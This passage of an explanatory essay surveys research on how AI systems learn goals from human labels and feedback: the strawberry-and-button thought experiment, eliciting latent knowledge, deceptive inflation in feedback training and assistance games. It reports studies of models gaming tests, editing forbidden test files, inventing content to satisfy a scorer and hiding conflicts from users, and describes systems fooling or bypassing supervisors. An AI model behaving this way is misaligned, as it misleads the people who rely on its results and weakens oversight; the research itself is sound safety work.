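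The added sentence gives the model information that isn't in the picture. A partition shows what the director can't see now, but people also talk about things they saw earlier. Someone who has just put a mug behind a cereal box may well ask for it, and a kitchen robot would need information about where the person put it to fetch the right mug.

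## Teaching an AI system a goal: which concept do the examples pick out?

If a kitchen robot fetches the wrong mug, its owner can point again. But a robot that has learned the wrong goal will get many things wrong, perhaps for a long time before anyone notices. Engineers usually give a learning system its goal as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Hardly anyone could write down such a rule for "a tidy kitchen", so people often label examples as good or bad, and the system infers the rule from them. Labelling examples is a form of pointing, and as with other pointing, the examples fit more than one concept.

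*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. A young child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult can therefore agree that everybody should get the same amount of juice but disagree about whether everybody did. The paper also mentions an image classifier that had learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Photographs of wolves on grass would correct that mistake, but other mistakes are harder to correct because the labels themselves favour the wrong concept.

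### The strawberry and the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in an online reference work, considers how people could teach an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its camera. One person places various objects on the pedestal. Another, the labeller, watches and presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. The system treats each press as a sign that the scene is an example of its goal. A press comes about like this:

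strawberry grows on a farm → somebody puts it on the pedestal → the labeller sees it → she takes it for a strawberry → she presses the button

The people want the system to learn about strawberries, but every link in this chain tends to go with the same label, so the goal might be "something from a strawberry farm", "a strawberry", "something the labeller takes for a strawberry" or "whatever makes the button go down". A system that aims to convince the labeller could use a realistic plastic strawberry, and one that aims to get the button pressed could build a small robot to press it. Both would succeed by the only measure the system has, which is whether the button goes down. Adding a supervisor with an override button would only make the chain longer, since the system could learn to fool or bypass the supervisor too.

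Suppose the training examples are 490 scenes with real strawberries, 10 with convincing plastic ones and 500 with other things. The labeller presses the button for all the strawberries, real and plastic. She also presses it once by accident when there is a scarf on the pedestal.

| What the goal might be | Wrong labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 11 |
| The labeller thinks there is a strawberry on the pedestal | 1 |
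| Something presses the button | 0 |

Concepts further along the chain fit the examples better because everything earlier affects the button through the later links. A concept about the button accounts for the effects of strawberries, plastic strawberries and banana peels, while a concept about strawberries can't account for the labeller's mistakes.

A few mislabelled examples can overcome a learner's initial preference for the concept "strawberry". Suppose the learner assumes that 1% of labels are random errors, and starts out thinking "strawberry" a million times as plausible as "what the labeller takes for a strawberry". Each plastic strawberry that the labeller labels as real multiplies the odds in favour of the second concept by 0.99/0.01, or 99. After three of them the two concepts are about equally likely, and after four the odds are 96 to 1 against "strawberry". If the labeller made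 no mistakes, the labels would fit all three concepts in the table equally well, so which one the learner settled on would depend on its initial preference.

The usual way to separate two meanings is to find a case that fits only one of them. Here, the system could press the button while the pedestal is empty. But the button would go down, and the system would count this as evidence that pressing the button was the goal.

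The problem may also appear late. A system that understands fruit but not people can't consider what the labeller thinks, so it may learn "strawberry" and pass every test. If it later comes to understand her psychology, it can form the concept "what the labeller thinks is a strawberry", which fits the old labels better. By then, the system is also more capable of acting on that concept.

### Ways to point past the button

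One remedy, which Arbital calls conservatism, is for the system to reach its goal in ways as similar as possible to the labelled examples. If people always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, the system would buy the same brand from the same shop. This would probably rule out the robot with legs, but it would also rule out new and better methods, which are often the reason for using such a system. Conservatism also depends on how similarity is measured, and a plastic strawberry is very similar to a real one in some respects.

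Alternatively, the system could ask people whether they meant strawberries or things that people take for strawberries. It would have to ask in words, or by describing an imaginary scene in detail, because a labeller shown a good plastic strawberry would be fooled and press the button. Current language models could ask in words, since they can already discuss the difference between a strawberry and a convincing fake. But the answer helps only if it changes what the system tries to do.

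The most specialised remedy is a learning method that looks for a simple, direct link between the object and the label, leaving out the labeller and her button. But the system's concept of a strawberry might still come to include the labeller, growing more complicated until it amounted to "has whatever shape and shine would convince this person". Arbital suggests limiting how complicated the concept can become once the system has learned it, or watching for signs that it has started to include facts about the labeller. The entry also proposes an experiment in which a simulated labeller makes regular mistakes and the system gets new opportunities to press the button after training.

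This remedy rightly treats predicting the labels and working out what the labeller meant as different tasks. A system could use a detailed model of the labeller to discount her mistakes instead of imitating them. Three-year-olds do something similar when a speaker is wrong about which toy is in a container. They attach the new word to the toy the speaker thinks is there. But they already know that the speaker wants to name a toy, and they know what is really inside. The system needs to know that the plastic strawberries are mistakes, and it can't learn this from the labels.

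### Caring about things that may not exist

Suppose a couple pay to have their names engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If an engineer removes the plaque just before launch, the couple will never find out, but they still won't have got what they wanted. They care about the plaque itself as well as believing that it is there.

This suggests that an AI system should aim at the things people care about, not at people's impressions of them. But those things are mostly latent variables in people's models of the world, which people infer from what they see and hear. Some may not correspond to anything outside those models. For example, if someone wants their ancestors' ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful system should do.

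AI researchers call this the pointers problem. In the simplest version, a person chooses the action that maximises

E[ U(X) | action ]

Here X stands for everything in the person's model of the world, including much that they never observe. U gives the value of each possible state of X, and E means the person averages over what they don't know. A system that plans with the person's model will repeat that model's errors. If it plans with a better model of its own, that model may contain nothing that U can be applied to.

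Observing the person's choices isn't enough to determine what they care about. Suppose a shopper values a real strawberry at 1 and a plastic one at 0, can't tell them apart on the stall, and thinks 90% of them are real. She will behave exactly like someone who values the sight of such a strawberry at 0.9. More generally, averaging a person's values over whatever they can't observe gives a second set of values that depends only on observations and actions and leads to the same behaviour. As with the indigo and navy cloth, no number of examples can distinguish the two. The difference would matter a great deal if the system could replace the strawberries with better fakes.

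*The Pointers Problem*, a follow-up discussion of several versions of the difficulty, uses Goodhart's law to explain why a rough match isn't enough. According to this law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once somebody tries hard to maximise it. Even if a system had a perfect model of how people judge options, searching for the options they rate most highly would turn up ones that look good but are not always good.

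Critics often reply that an advanced system will understand English, so people can just tell it what they want. Those who take the problem seriously answer that the system may have the right concept without that concept guiding what it does. Suppose engineers train a system to get someone to press a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a power station design. The system may understand exactly what kind of power station the person wants and still produce a design with defects that nobody will notice until after the button has been pressed.

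The critics respond that finding the concept and getting the system to pursue it are separate problems. People could explain human happiness to an alien until it understood the concept as they do, and the alien might still not care whether anyone was happy. This seems right. Both problems need to be solved, but they may need quite different methods. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, for example, might help find a match for "tree", but they don't give a system the goal of planting trees.

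Some critics of the ghost example object that someone can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, so if there are none, the system need not do anything about them. This objection works for an isolated belief but not for a moral code that rests entirely on pleasing one's ancestors. People who lose such a belief usually keep some of the values that depended on it and revise others. One proposal is therefore for the system to adjust people's concepts in ways they would endorse, instead of applying a translation someone else has worked out. The proposal is attractive, but the system would still have to learn what people would endorse, and it might misread their examples of that too. *The Pointers Problem* likewise treats telling a system to do what people would want as an additional problem.

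A more sceptical view is that people have no single set of values to find. What they want depends on how one models them, and different models suit different purposes, just as 22/7 and 355/113 are both useful approximations to pi. Even if this is true, each model would describe people as wanting things such as happiness or strawberries, and the system would still need to know what those are.

### Working out what Alice knows

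People also show what they want by how they act. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone who acts on it. In the usual version, the observer assumes that this person plans with a correct understanding of what each action would lead to:

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

where R is a possible reward function and "path" is the series of actions the observer saw. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, drop this assumption. Their observer infers the reward function together with C, the person's own simplified understanding of the situation, which they call a construal:

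P(R, C | path) = P(path | R, C) × P(R, C) / P(path)

The observer calculates P(path | R, C) by multiplying the probabilities of each step for someone who wants R and understands the situation as C.

In their example, Alice is looking for coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. Alice prefers the bakery, but she assumes that all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

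Some made-up numbers show how the joint calculation avoids this. Suppose the courtyard gate is open on the first morning, when Alice goes to the bakery, and closed on the next two, when she goes to the restaurant. If both places seem reachable to her, there is a 95% chance that she goes to the one she prefers. If only one seems reachable, she always goes there.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked building | Probability of the three trips |
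|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.950 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.050 |

If all four rows are equally likely beforehand, the observer who considers them all assigns a 91% probability to Alice preferring the bakery. The observer who considers only the two rows where she knows about the building assigns 5%. The first figure is high mainly because of the morning with the open gate, when Alice's choice didn't depend on what she knew about the building. Without that morning, the first observer would assign only 35% and the second 0.3%. The first estimate would still be better, because it reflects real doubt.

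Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the person's construal:

loss ≤ D × γ × Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²

D is the largest difference between what an action would really lead to and what the person expects, on a scale from 0 to 2. Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward or penalty for one step, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. The limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1, so the risk is greatest for long-term plans. But the limit is informative only when the misunderstanding is small. If γ is 0.9 and Rₘₐₓ is 1, the limit is 90 × D, while the total rewards of any two plans can differ by at most 20. For someone like Alice who thinks an open door is locked, D is 2 and the limit is 180, far above that maximum.

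The researchers tested the idea with simulated people in three mazes. Each maze contained blocks with light blue notches that people could walk through, but some of the simulated people didn't realise this. One of these preferred a pink goal but could reach it without a notch in only one maze, and went to a yellow goal in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this person preferred yellow, whereas the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

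One hundred people then watched replays of the same routes and judged whether each simulated person preferred pink and knew about the notches. In the difficult case, 70% correctly said that the person preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% were right about the preference. The judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one. Each correlation rests on only four cases, so the difficult case is more useful evidence.

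This shows that people can reason about someone else's understanding of a scene, but not that they would do so unprompted, because the instructions had told them that some people overlook the notches and might therefore think a goal was out of reach. The task was also easier for the joint method because the researchers gave it only two possible construals, one of which was always right. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook. A longer list of construals is more likely to include the right one, but it also lets more reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if Alice might believe anything about the buildings, we can infer very little from her trips about where she likes her coffee.

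### A teacher who sorts things differently

A teacher and learner can also misunderstand each other when they know all the same facts but differ over which things are alike. Suppose a teacher who groups crockery by shape uses "dax" to mean mug, and picks the mug with the most typical shape as an example. If that mug is an unusual green and the learner groups things mainly by colour, the learner will apply the word to green bowls.

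Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, measured the effect with computer teachers and 480 human students. The items were either blank squares or drawings of dinosaurs, arranged in a grid so that their positions showed how similar they were. The teacher labelled one item from each category, the one nearest the category's centre in the teacher's own grid. The student saw those labels and sorted the rest. To make some teachers match their students less well, the researchers shuffled the items in the teacher's grid, so that an item at the centre of a category for the teacher might be at the edge for the student.

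Students generally did better when the two grids were more alike. A teacher who made no mistakes but had an alignment score of only 0.3 got about the same results as one who scored 0.8 but mislabelled 40% of the items.

The comparison is indirect because people learned only from teachers who made no mistakes. The researchers simulated the mistakes afterwards by changing the correct answers and re-marking the students' work. The pattern was also less clear when each column of the grid was a category, because people did not seem to expect such categories and often used their own strategies.

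The researchers also simulated assigning students to teachers based on both alignment and accuracy. With groups of similar students, the average score was 38%, compared with 37% when every student got the most accurate teacher. With students who varied independently, both methods averaged 39%. The best possible assignments would have scored 43% and 49% respectively, so this way of using alignment achieved little of the possible improvement.

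A teacher who knew how each student's grid was arranged did much better with a single student than with a whole class, because examples that suited one student did not suit the others. A single set of labelled examples would presumably have the same problem if it were used to teach several AI systems that represent the items differently. But in the experiment, machines taught people, and the simulated students simply copied the label of the nearest example, so the results are not much evidence about how a large neural network learns a goal from people.

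### Understanding a request and acting on it

Much of this may seem out of date, because current AI models can often say what a person meant and then do something else. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that when it asked models that had exploited a scoring rule, they acknowledged that the user didn't want this. If the models already had the right concept and weren't acting on it, better ways to communicate concepts would not have helped.

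Ozer and Nti (2026) report similar behaviour in newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the specification might say that a palindrome checker should ignore punctuation, while one test might require it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They instructed the models to follow the specification, told them the task was done when all the tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the faulty one.

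Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models noted the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly told the user about it only 27% of the time. What a model said about cheating also poorly predicted whether it would cheat. GPT-5.6 had never approved of a shortcut when the researchers asked it about imaginary dilemmas.

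The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification takes priority over the tests. Seven models made 280 attempts with this sentence and never cheated. This condition was not part of the planned experiment, but the result weakens the claim that the models already knew what the user wanted. They knew that a test contradicted the specification, but they may not have known which of the two mattered more to the user. At least some of the cheating could have come from an unclear goal. That would not excuse editing the tests, which the instructions forbade, or keeping quiet about the conflict, which an assistant should mention when it doesn't know which instruction matters more.

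But clear instructions don't always work. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested somewhat older models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something nobody intended. All the leading models they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the settings. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them was empty. The model read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of the missing article. Explicitly telling models not to exploit a particular weakness, or giving them a way to abandon the task, made such behaviour much less common but did not eliminate it.

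Training seems to be one cause. The researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training, in which models earn rewards partly for solving mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. In all four pairs, the model exploited its instructions more often after training, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the models without reasoning training made too little progress on some tasks to cheat.

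These results show another form of the strawberry problem. An automatic check takes the place of the labeller's button, and training rewards whatever passes it. Even if a model has learned from text what users want from a program, training can still encourage it to aim at passing the check, because the rewards don't depend on which concept the model was following when it passed.

A model can also fail to act on what someone meant when there is no score to exploit. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested six open models on messages in which people shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some messages began by suggesting that the sender was proud of it and wanted recognition, and others began by asking for blunt criticism, but all ended with the same words. Kwon trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the kind of message from the model's internal activity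 just before it replied. The probe was right every time in all six models, even for openings with wording not used in its training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

Three of the models still offered unwanted feedback in about 35% to 43% of their replies to people who wanted recognition. When Kwon shifted their internal activity in a direction closely related to the one the probe had found, the rate fell to between 2% and 15%. The information needed for a better reply was therefore present in these models but had little effect on their replies by default. The other three models already replied suitably at least 82% of the time. Kwon is a single independent researcher who tested fairly small models, and some people who proudly describe a birdhouse they made may not mind a suggestion. At the strength that worked best, the shift could also override an explicit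 request for criticism, so it is not yet a reliable way to get a model to do what someone meant.

A robot can also fail to carry out a request that it has interpreted correctly. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) examines commercial robots in which a large language model interprets what the user says and a smaller system turns the interpretation into movement. The language model may misinterpret the request, or it may interpret it correctly but the smaller system may have only a few built-in actions, none of which quite fits. For example, a user might want a full mug moved without spilling, but even if the language model interprets this correctly, the robot may have only one speed.

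A tester can find out which kind of failure has occurred by asking the system about a difficult case and separately giving it the chance to act in one. The results for the strawberry task might look like this.

| Does a plastic strawberry count? | What the system puts on the pedestal when plastic is easier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Real strawberry | No failure on this case |
| "No" | Plastic strawberry | Has the right meaning but doesn't act on it |
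| "Yes" | Plastic strawberry | Has the wrong meaning |
| "Yes" | Real strawberry | Has the wrong meaning, with no harm so far |

A system that has learned the wrong meaning needs clearer instructions or more varied examples. If it has learned the right meaning but doesn't act on it, changing what its training rewards is more likely to help. The system's answer to the question is only partial evidence, because it may have learned to give answers that people like. A probe of its internal activity could be a useful check. In either case, somebody also has to be able to tell whether the strawberry on the pedestal is real.

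## When the human teacher sees less than the AI system

In the mug scene, the cereal box blocked the learner's view. When a person teaches a capable AI system, the teacher may be the one who sees less, because the system can act faster than she can follow and use methods she doesn't understand. She can judge only what she sees, and the system learns from those judgements.

### The diamond in the vault

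In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system searches through sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would like. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might end with the diamond gone but the camera still showing a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some form represent that the diamond would be gone. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting the system to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge."

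An obvious approach is to add a part that answers questions, called a reporter, and train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, looks up where the prediction model puts the diamond and expresses this in human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

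| Situation | Camera shows | "Is the diamond there?" Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: an obvious theft | Empty stand | No | No |
| Later: a loss nobody could notice | Diamond | No | Yes |

More examples like those in the first two rows can't distinguish the reporters, just as bolts of cloth couldn't distinguish indigo from navy. Any wrong answers from people would favour the human simulator, as the plastic strawberries favoured a concept about the labeller.

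Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better examples. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. A reporter that simulated an ordinary onlooker would get some answers wrong. But one that simulated a very thorough onlooker, who checked for everything the operator might have thought of, would get them right and still fail when the system used facts that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more, which would let people label harder cases, but the system might learn things faster than the assistants could explain them. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts the video best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and they would no longer know how to answer the question.

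Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe any consistent case in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that the training examples leave the choice between reporters open, but not which reporter a real system would learn. They find it plausible that it would learn the direct translator, because the prediction model already represents what is going on and translating this may be the most natural way to answer. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) still described the problem as open.

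### Training on what looks good

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, also depends on what people see. Evaluators compare pairs of results and say which they prefer. A program uses these choices to estimate how much the evaluators value each result, and the system learns to produce results with high estimated values. Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what the system did.

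Let s be everything that happened, o(s) what the evaluator saw of it, and G(s) its true value to her. B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to s′ having happened when she has seen o. She can only judge s by averaging over what might have happened:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over every possible s′

and she prefers a to b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [G_obs(a) − G_obs(b)]))

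where β measures how reliably she picks the result she judges better. The standard method assumes that she saw everything, so it takes these choices as evidence about G. With enough comparisons it learns G_obs instead, apart from a constant that makes no difference. If π is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, training then maximises

J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(s) under π

when the evaluator would want it to maximise J(π), the average of G(s).

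Suppose a kitchen robot washes a mug and the evaluator sees only the outside. A clean inside is worth 10 to her, a dirty one 0, and each minute the robot takes subtracts 1. She doesn't know how long a proper wash takes, so she can't infer from the time whether the inside is clean. The table gives the true value of each action the robot can take, along with the value assigned by an evaluator who always assumes an unseen inside is clean and by one who gives it an even chance of being clean.

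| What the robot does | True value | Judged by a trusting evaluator | Judged by a doubtful evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinses it in one minute, leaving the inside dirty | −1 | **9** | 4 |
| Scrubs it clean in three minutes | **7** | 7 | 2 |
| Scrubs it, then takes two more minutes to show her the inside | 5 | 5 | **5** |

The trusting evaluator trains the robot to rinse. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the system makes the evaluator overestimate its results more on average than the best policy does, and so scores higher on J_obs. The robot need not intend to deceive anyone, since training selects rinsing because it scores well.

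The doubtful evaluator trains the robot to spend two minutes proving that the mug is clean, even though she would be better off if it just scrubbed the mug. This is called overjustification. The evaluator underestimates the system less than she would if it followed the best policy, but she gets less of what she wants.

Neither evaluator trains the robot to scrub and do nothing more. The only difference she can see between scrubbing and rinsing is the extra time, so scrubbing looks 2 points worse however much she trusts the robot. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Suppose training settles on a policy that gets the highest J_obs but is not truly best, while the truly best policy gets a lower J_obs. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

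The result depends on the evaluator not knowing the policy. If she knew that this robot only ever rinses mugs, and reasoned perfectly, she would give the rinsed mug −1 and J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. They also assume that evaluators weigh probabilities consistently, which they consider optimistic, so they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

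### Allowing for what the evaluator could not see

A system that knew what the evaluator believed could interpret her choices differently. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons then determine G, up to a constant, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here im Γ is the set of value assignments that some reward function could produce, and ker B is the set of changes to the values that alter no judged value. The condition therefore requires that any real change in what the evaluator wants would change at least one of her judgements.

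The doubtful evaluator's judgements meet this condition, provided the system knows that value depends only on whether the inside is clean and how long the job takes. She gives rinsing 2 points more than scrubbing, and rinsing takes two minutes less, so each extra minute lowers the score she gives by 1 point. She gives the mug she was shown 3 points more than the scrubbed one, although it took two minutes longer, so she values seeing a clean inside 5 points more than an even chance of one. A clean inside is therefore worth 10 points more than a dirty one, and the system can work out that it should scrub.

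The trusting evaluator's judgements don't meet this condition. She thinks every inside is clean, so her scores differ only because of time, and they would be the same whether a dirty inside was worth 0 or −1,000 to her. The doubtful evaluator's judgements would also leave that value undetermined if the robot had no way to show the inside.

The system's assumptions about the evaluator's beliefs also have to be roughly right. If she gives an unseen inside a 50% chance of being clean and the system assumes 55%, it infers a difference of 11.1 instead of 10. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in these assumptions cause only small errors in the inferred values when the condition holds. But the more she trusts that an unseen inside is clean, the smaller the errors must be. If she gives it a 98% chance and the system assumes 96%, the system infers a difference of 5, half the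 true one.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases where the learning program knew the evaluator's beliefs. With the correction, the program found the best policy in three cases, while the standard method found it in none. In one of the three, the feedback fit more than one set of values, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also constructed a case where some values that fit the feedback would lead to a policy even worse than the one the standard method learns, so the correction isn't always safe when the feedback is ambiguous.

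Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model the evaluator more realistically. People don't assign a probability to every possible course of events, so they assume that she thinks in terms of features, such as "clean inside", and scores what she observes by adding up how much she likes the features she believes are present. Her scores determine her values if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features she believes are present after various observations.

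For example, suppose the teacher always thinks that the inside and underside of a mug are either both clean or both dirty. The system can learn from her scores how much she values the two being clean together, but not how much she values each. One observation that made her believe the inside was clean and the underside dirty would be enough to separate the two values. Her belief could even be false, because the system only has to know that she held it.

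Finding out what she believes is the hard part. Lang and Forré prove that the system can use a different set of features from hers, as long as a simple translation leads from its features to hers in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest taking the features from inside a large AI model, but leave testing this preliminary proposal to future work. Their proof assumes that such a translation exists, and the vault example casts doubt on a similar assumption.

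*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner with a partial view. It points out that a reward model that uses only the latest observation can't distinguish situations that look the same but have different histories, while a model that keeps probabilities for the hidden state can. This helps a system that can't see what its user wants, but it doesn't show the user any more of what the system did.

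### A shared reward that only the human knows

The evaluator with the mug only judges. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the human and the robot as partners in what researchers now call an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, though both know how likely each value was at the start.

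The robot aims to maximise the human teacher's reward, so it doesn't adopt her desires as its own. If she wants coffee, it should bring her some, not start wanting coffee itself. Both benefit when she teaches and the robot learns, although teaching and learning aren't written into the rules of the game.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show why a person teaching a robot shouldn't simply do whatever is best at the time. The two make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

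Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. More generally, when she prefers staples, one of each is the better choice if

1 + 50 > 92 × (1 − θ)

which holds when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the range extends up to about 0.55.

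This example shows the principle, but the benefit is small. Averaged over all values of θ, her small sacrifice raises the total reward only from 69 to about 69.3, because it matters only when her preferences are nearly equal. The researchers also used 500 random reward functions to simulate a robot that learned from a route through a grid. The robot did better when the route visited several valuable places than when it went straight to the best one and stayed there. Nearly all the demonstrators in Sumers and colleagues' game just played well, so people may not teach this way unless somebody suggests it.

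The calculation assumes that the human and the robot can settle on their strategies before she learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how independent partners would reach matching strategies, which is the problem in Lewis's game. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human's best action depends on both her goal and the robot's current belief. Both players can calculate that belief in theory, but a real user would often have to guess it.

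Researchers have scaled up these games. Earlier studies had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, with goals such as collecting lemons, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Having that many possibilities makes the game more like helping a real person, but it doesn't show what happens when that person can't see what the assistant sees.

### The cost of expecting a lesson

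People may choose their actions in order to teach, and a robot could try to account for this. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. A literal human just pursues her goal, and a literal robot assumes that she is literal. A pedagogic human chooses actions that would inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic.

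In their example, a robot watches someone walk and has to infer whether the grass is off limits. If walking on the grass is fine, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic one always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that the grass is fine, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that to one in three. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes she would have taken the grass if she could. If she was only going for a walk, one in three is correct and the pedagogic robot has no good reason to be certain. If she was teaching, the literal robot is too hesitant, but its best guess is still correct.

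Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds in any game where the two share a payoff. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first step holds because R₁ is the best reply to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with a literal robot, and the third because R₀ is the best reply to H₀. So wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is never better, and may be worse, than failing to notice that she is.

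They also tested the robots on demonstrations by 60 people in a game with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some participants played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and earn them a bonus. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. But even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

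One reason is that the people asked to teach varied, and the teaching model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the results with real people, who must have differed from the model in other ways too. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help either, because predicting what people do more accurately doesn't guarantee inferring what they want more accurately.

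This is fairly strong evidence against building a robot that relies on one detailed model of how people teach, though it comes from a single simple game. The models that learn the meaning of "fep" from one poodle carry the same risk, because their speed comes from assuming that the teacher is careful.

### When each side sees something different

Both players in Hadfield-Menell's game see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and found three reasons why an assistant that fully shares a person's goal might still reduce what that person can see.

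The assistant may know something it can't say. Suppose only the assistant can see that three of the ten mugs on a shelf are cracked. It may do best to put those three away before the person chooses one. She sees fewer mugs but picks a sound one. If she knows that the assistant always removes cracked mugs, she can also tell from the gaps on the shelf which ones were cracked, so she ends up with more information overall.

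Another reason is to find out what she wants. If she simply takes the option she likes best of those she sees, the assistant may learn more useful things about her preferences by changing which options she appears to have.

Finally, withholding information can help a human who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two options is worth nothing, the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the human errs more often when the options are close in value. By the formula that Emmons and colleagues use, her choice is worth about 3.93 on average if the assistant tells her only which option is better, and about 3.86 if it also tells her by how much. The gain from withholding the size of the difference is small and depends on that model of human error.

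Communication removes the first two reasons. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both sides can send each other everything they know without effort or delay, there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant hides nothing and the person can take what she sees at face value. The assistant also has no need to hide anything if it knows nothing that she doesn't and she responds in the best way to its strategy. Emmons and colleagues add that real communication takes time and effort, and that the person and the assistant may misunderstand each other.

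All of this assumes that the assistant shares her goal. She can't tell from looking at the shelf whether the assistant removed cracked mugs or mugs it had failed to wash. This puts her in the position of Lang and colleagues' evaluator, and gives her a good reason to prefer an assistant that leaves everything in view and explains in words what it knows.

### Asking, restating and showing

A system that is uncertain what someone means can ask. This is worth doing when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by how bad it would be, is greater than the inconvenience of the question. If a robot estimates a 20% chance that it has the wrong mug in mind, and bringing the wrong one is ten times as bad as asking, then guessing is on average twice as bad as asking.

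Language models ask less often than this rule suggests. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could judge that a question was ambiguous when asked to, but rarely showed this when simply answering. Giving them relevant documents made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The models that took both maps as a sign that two people had the same van in mind behaved similarly. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice.

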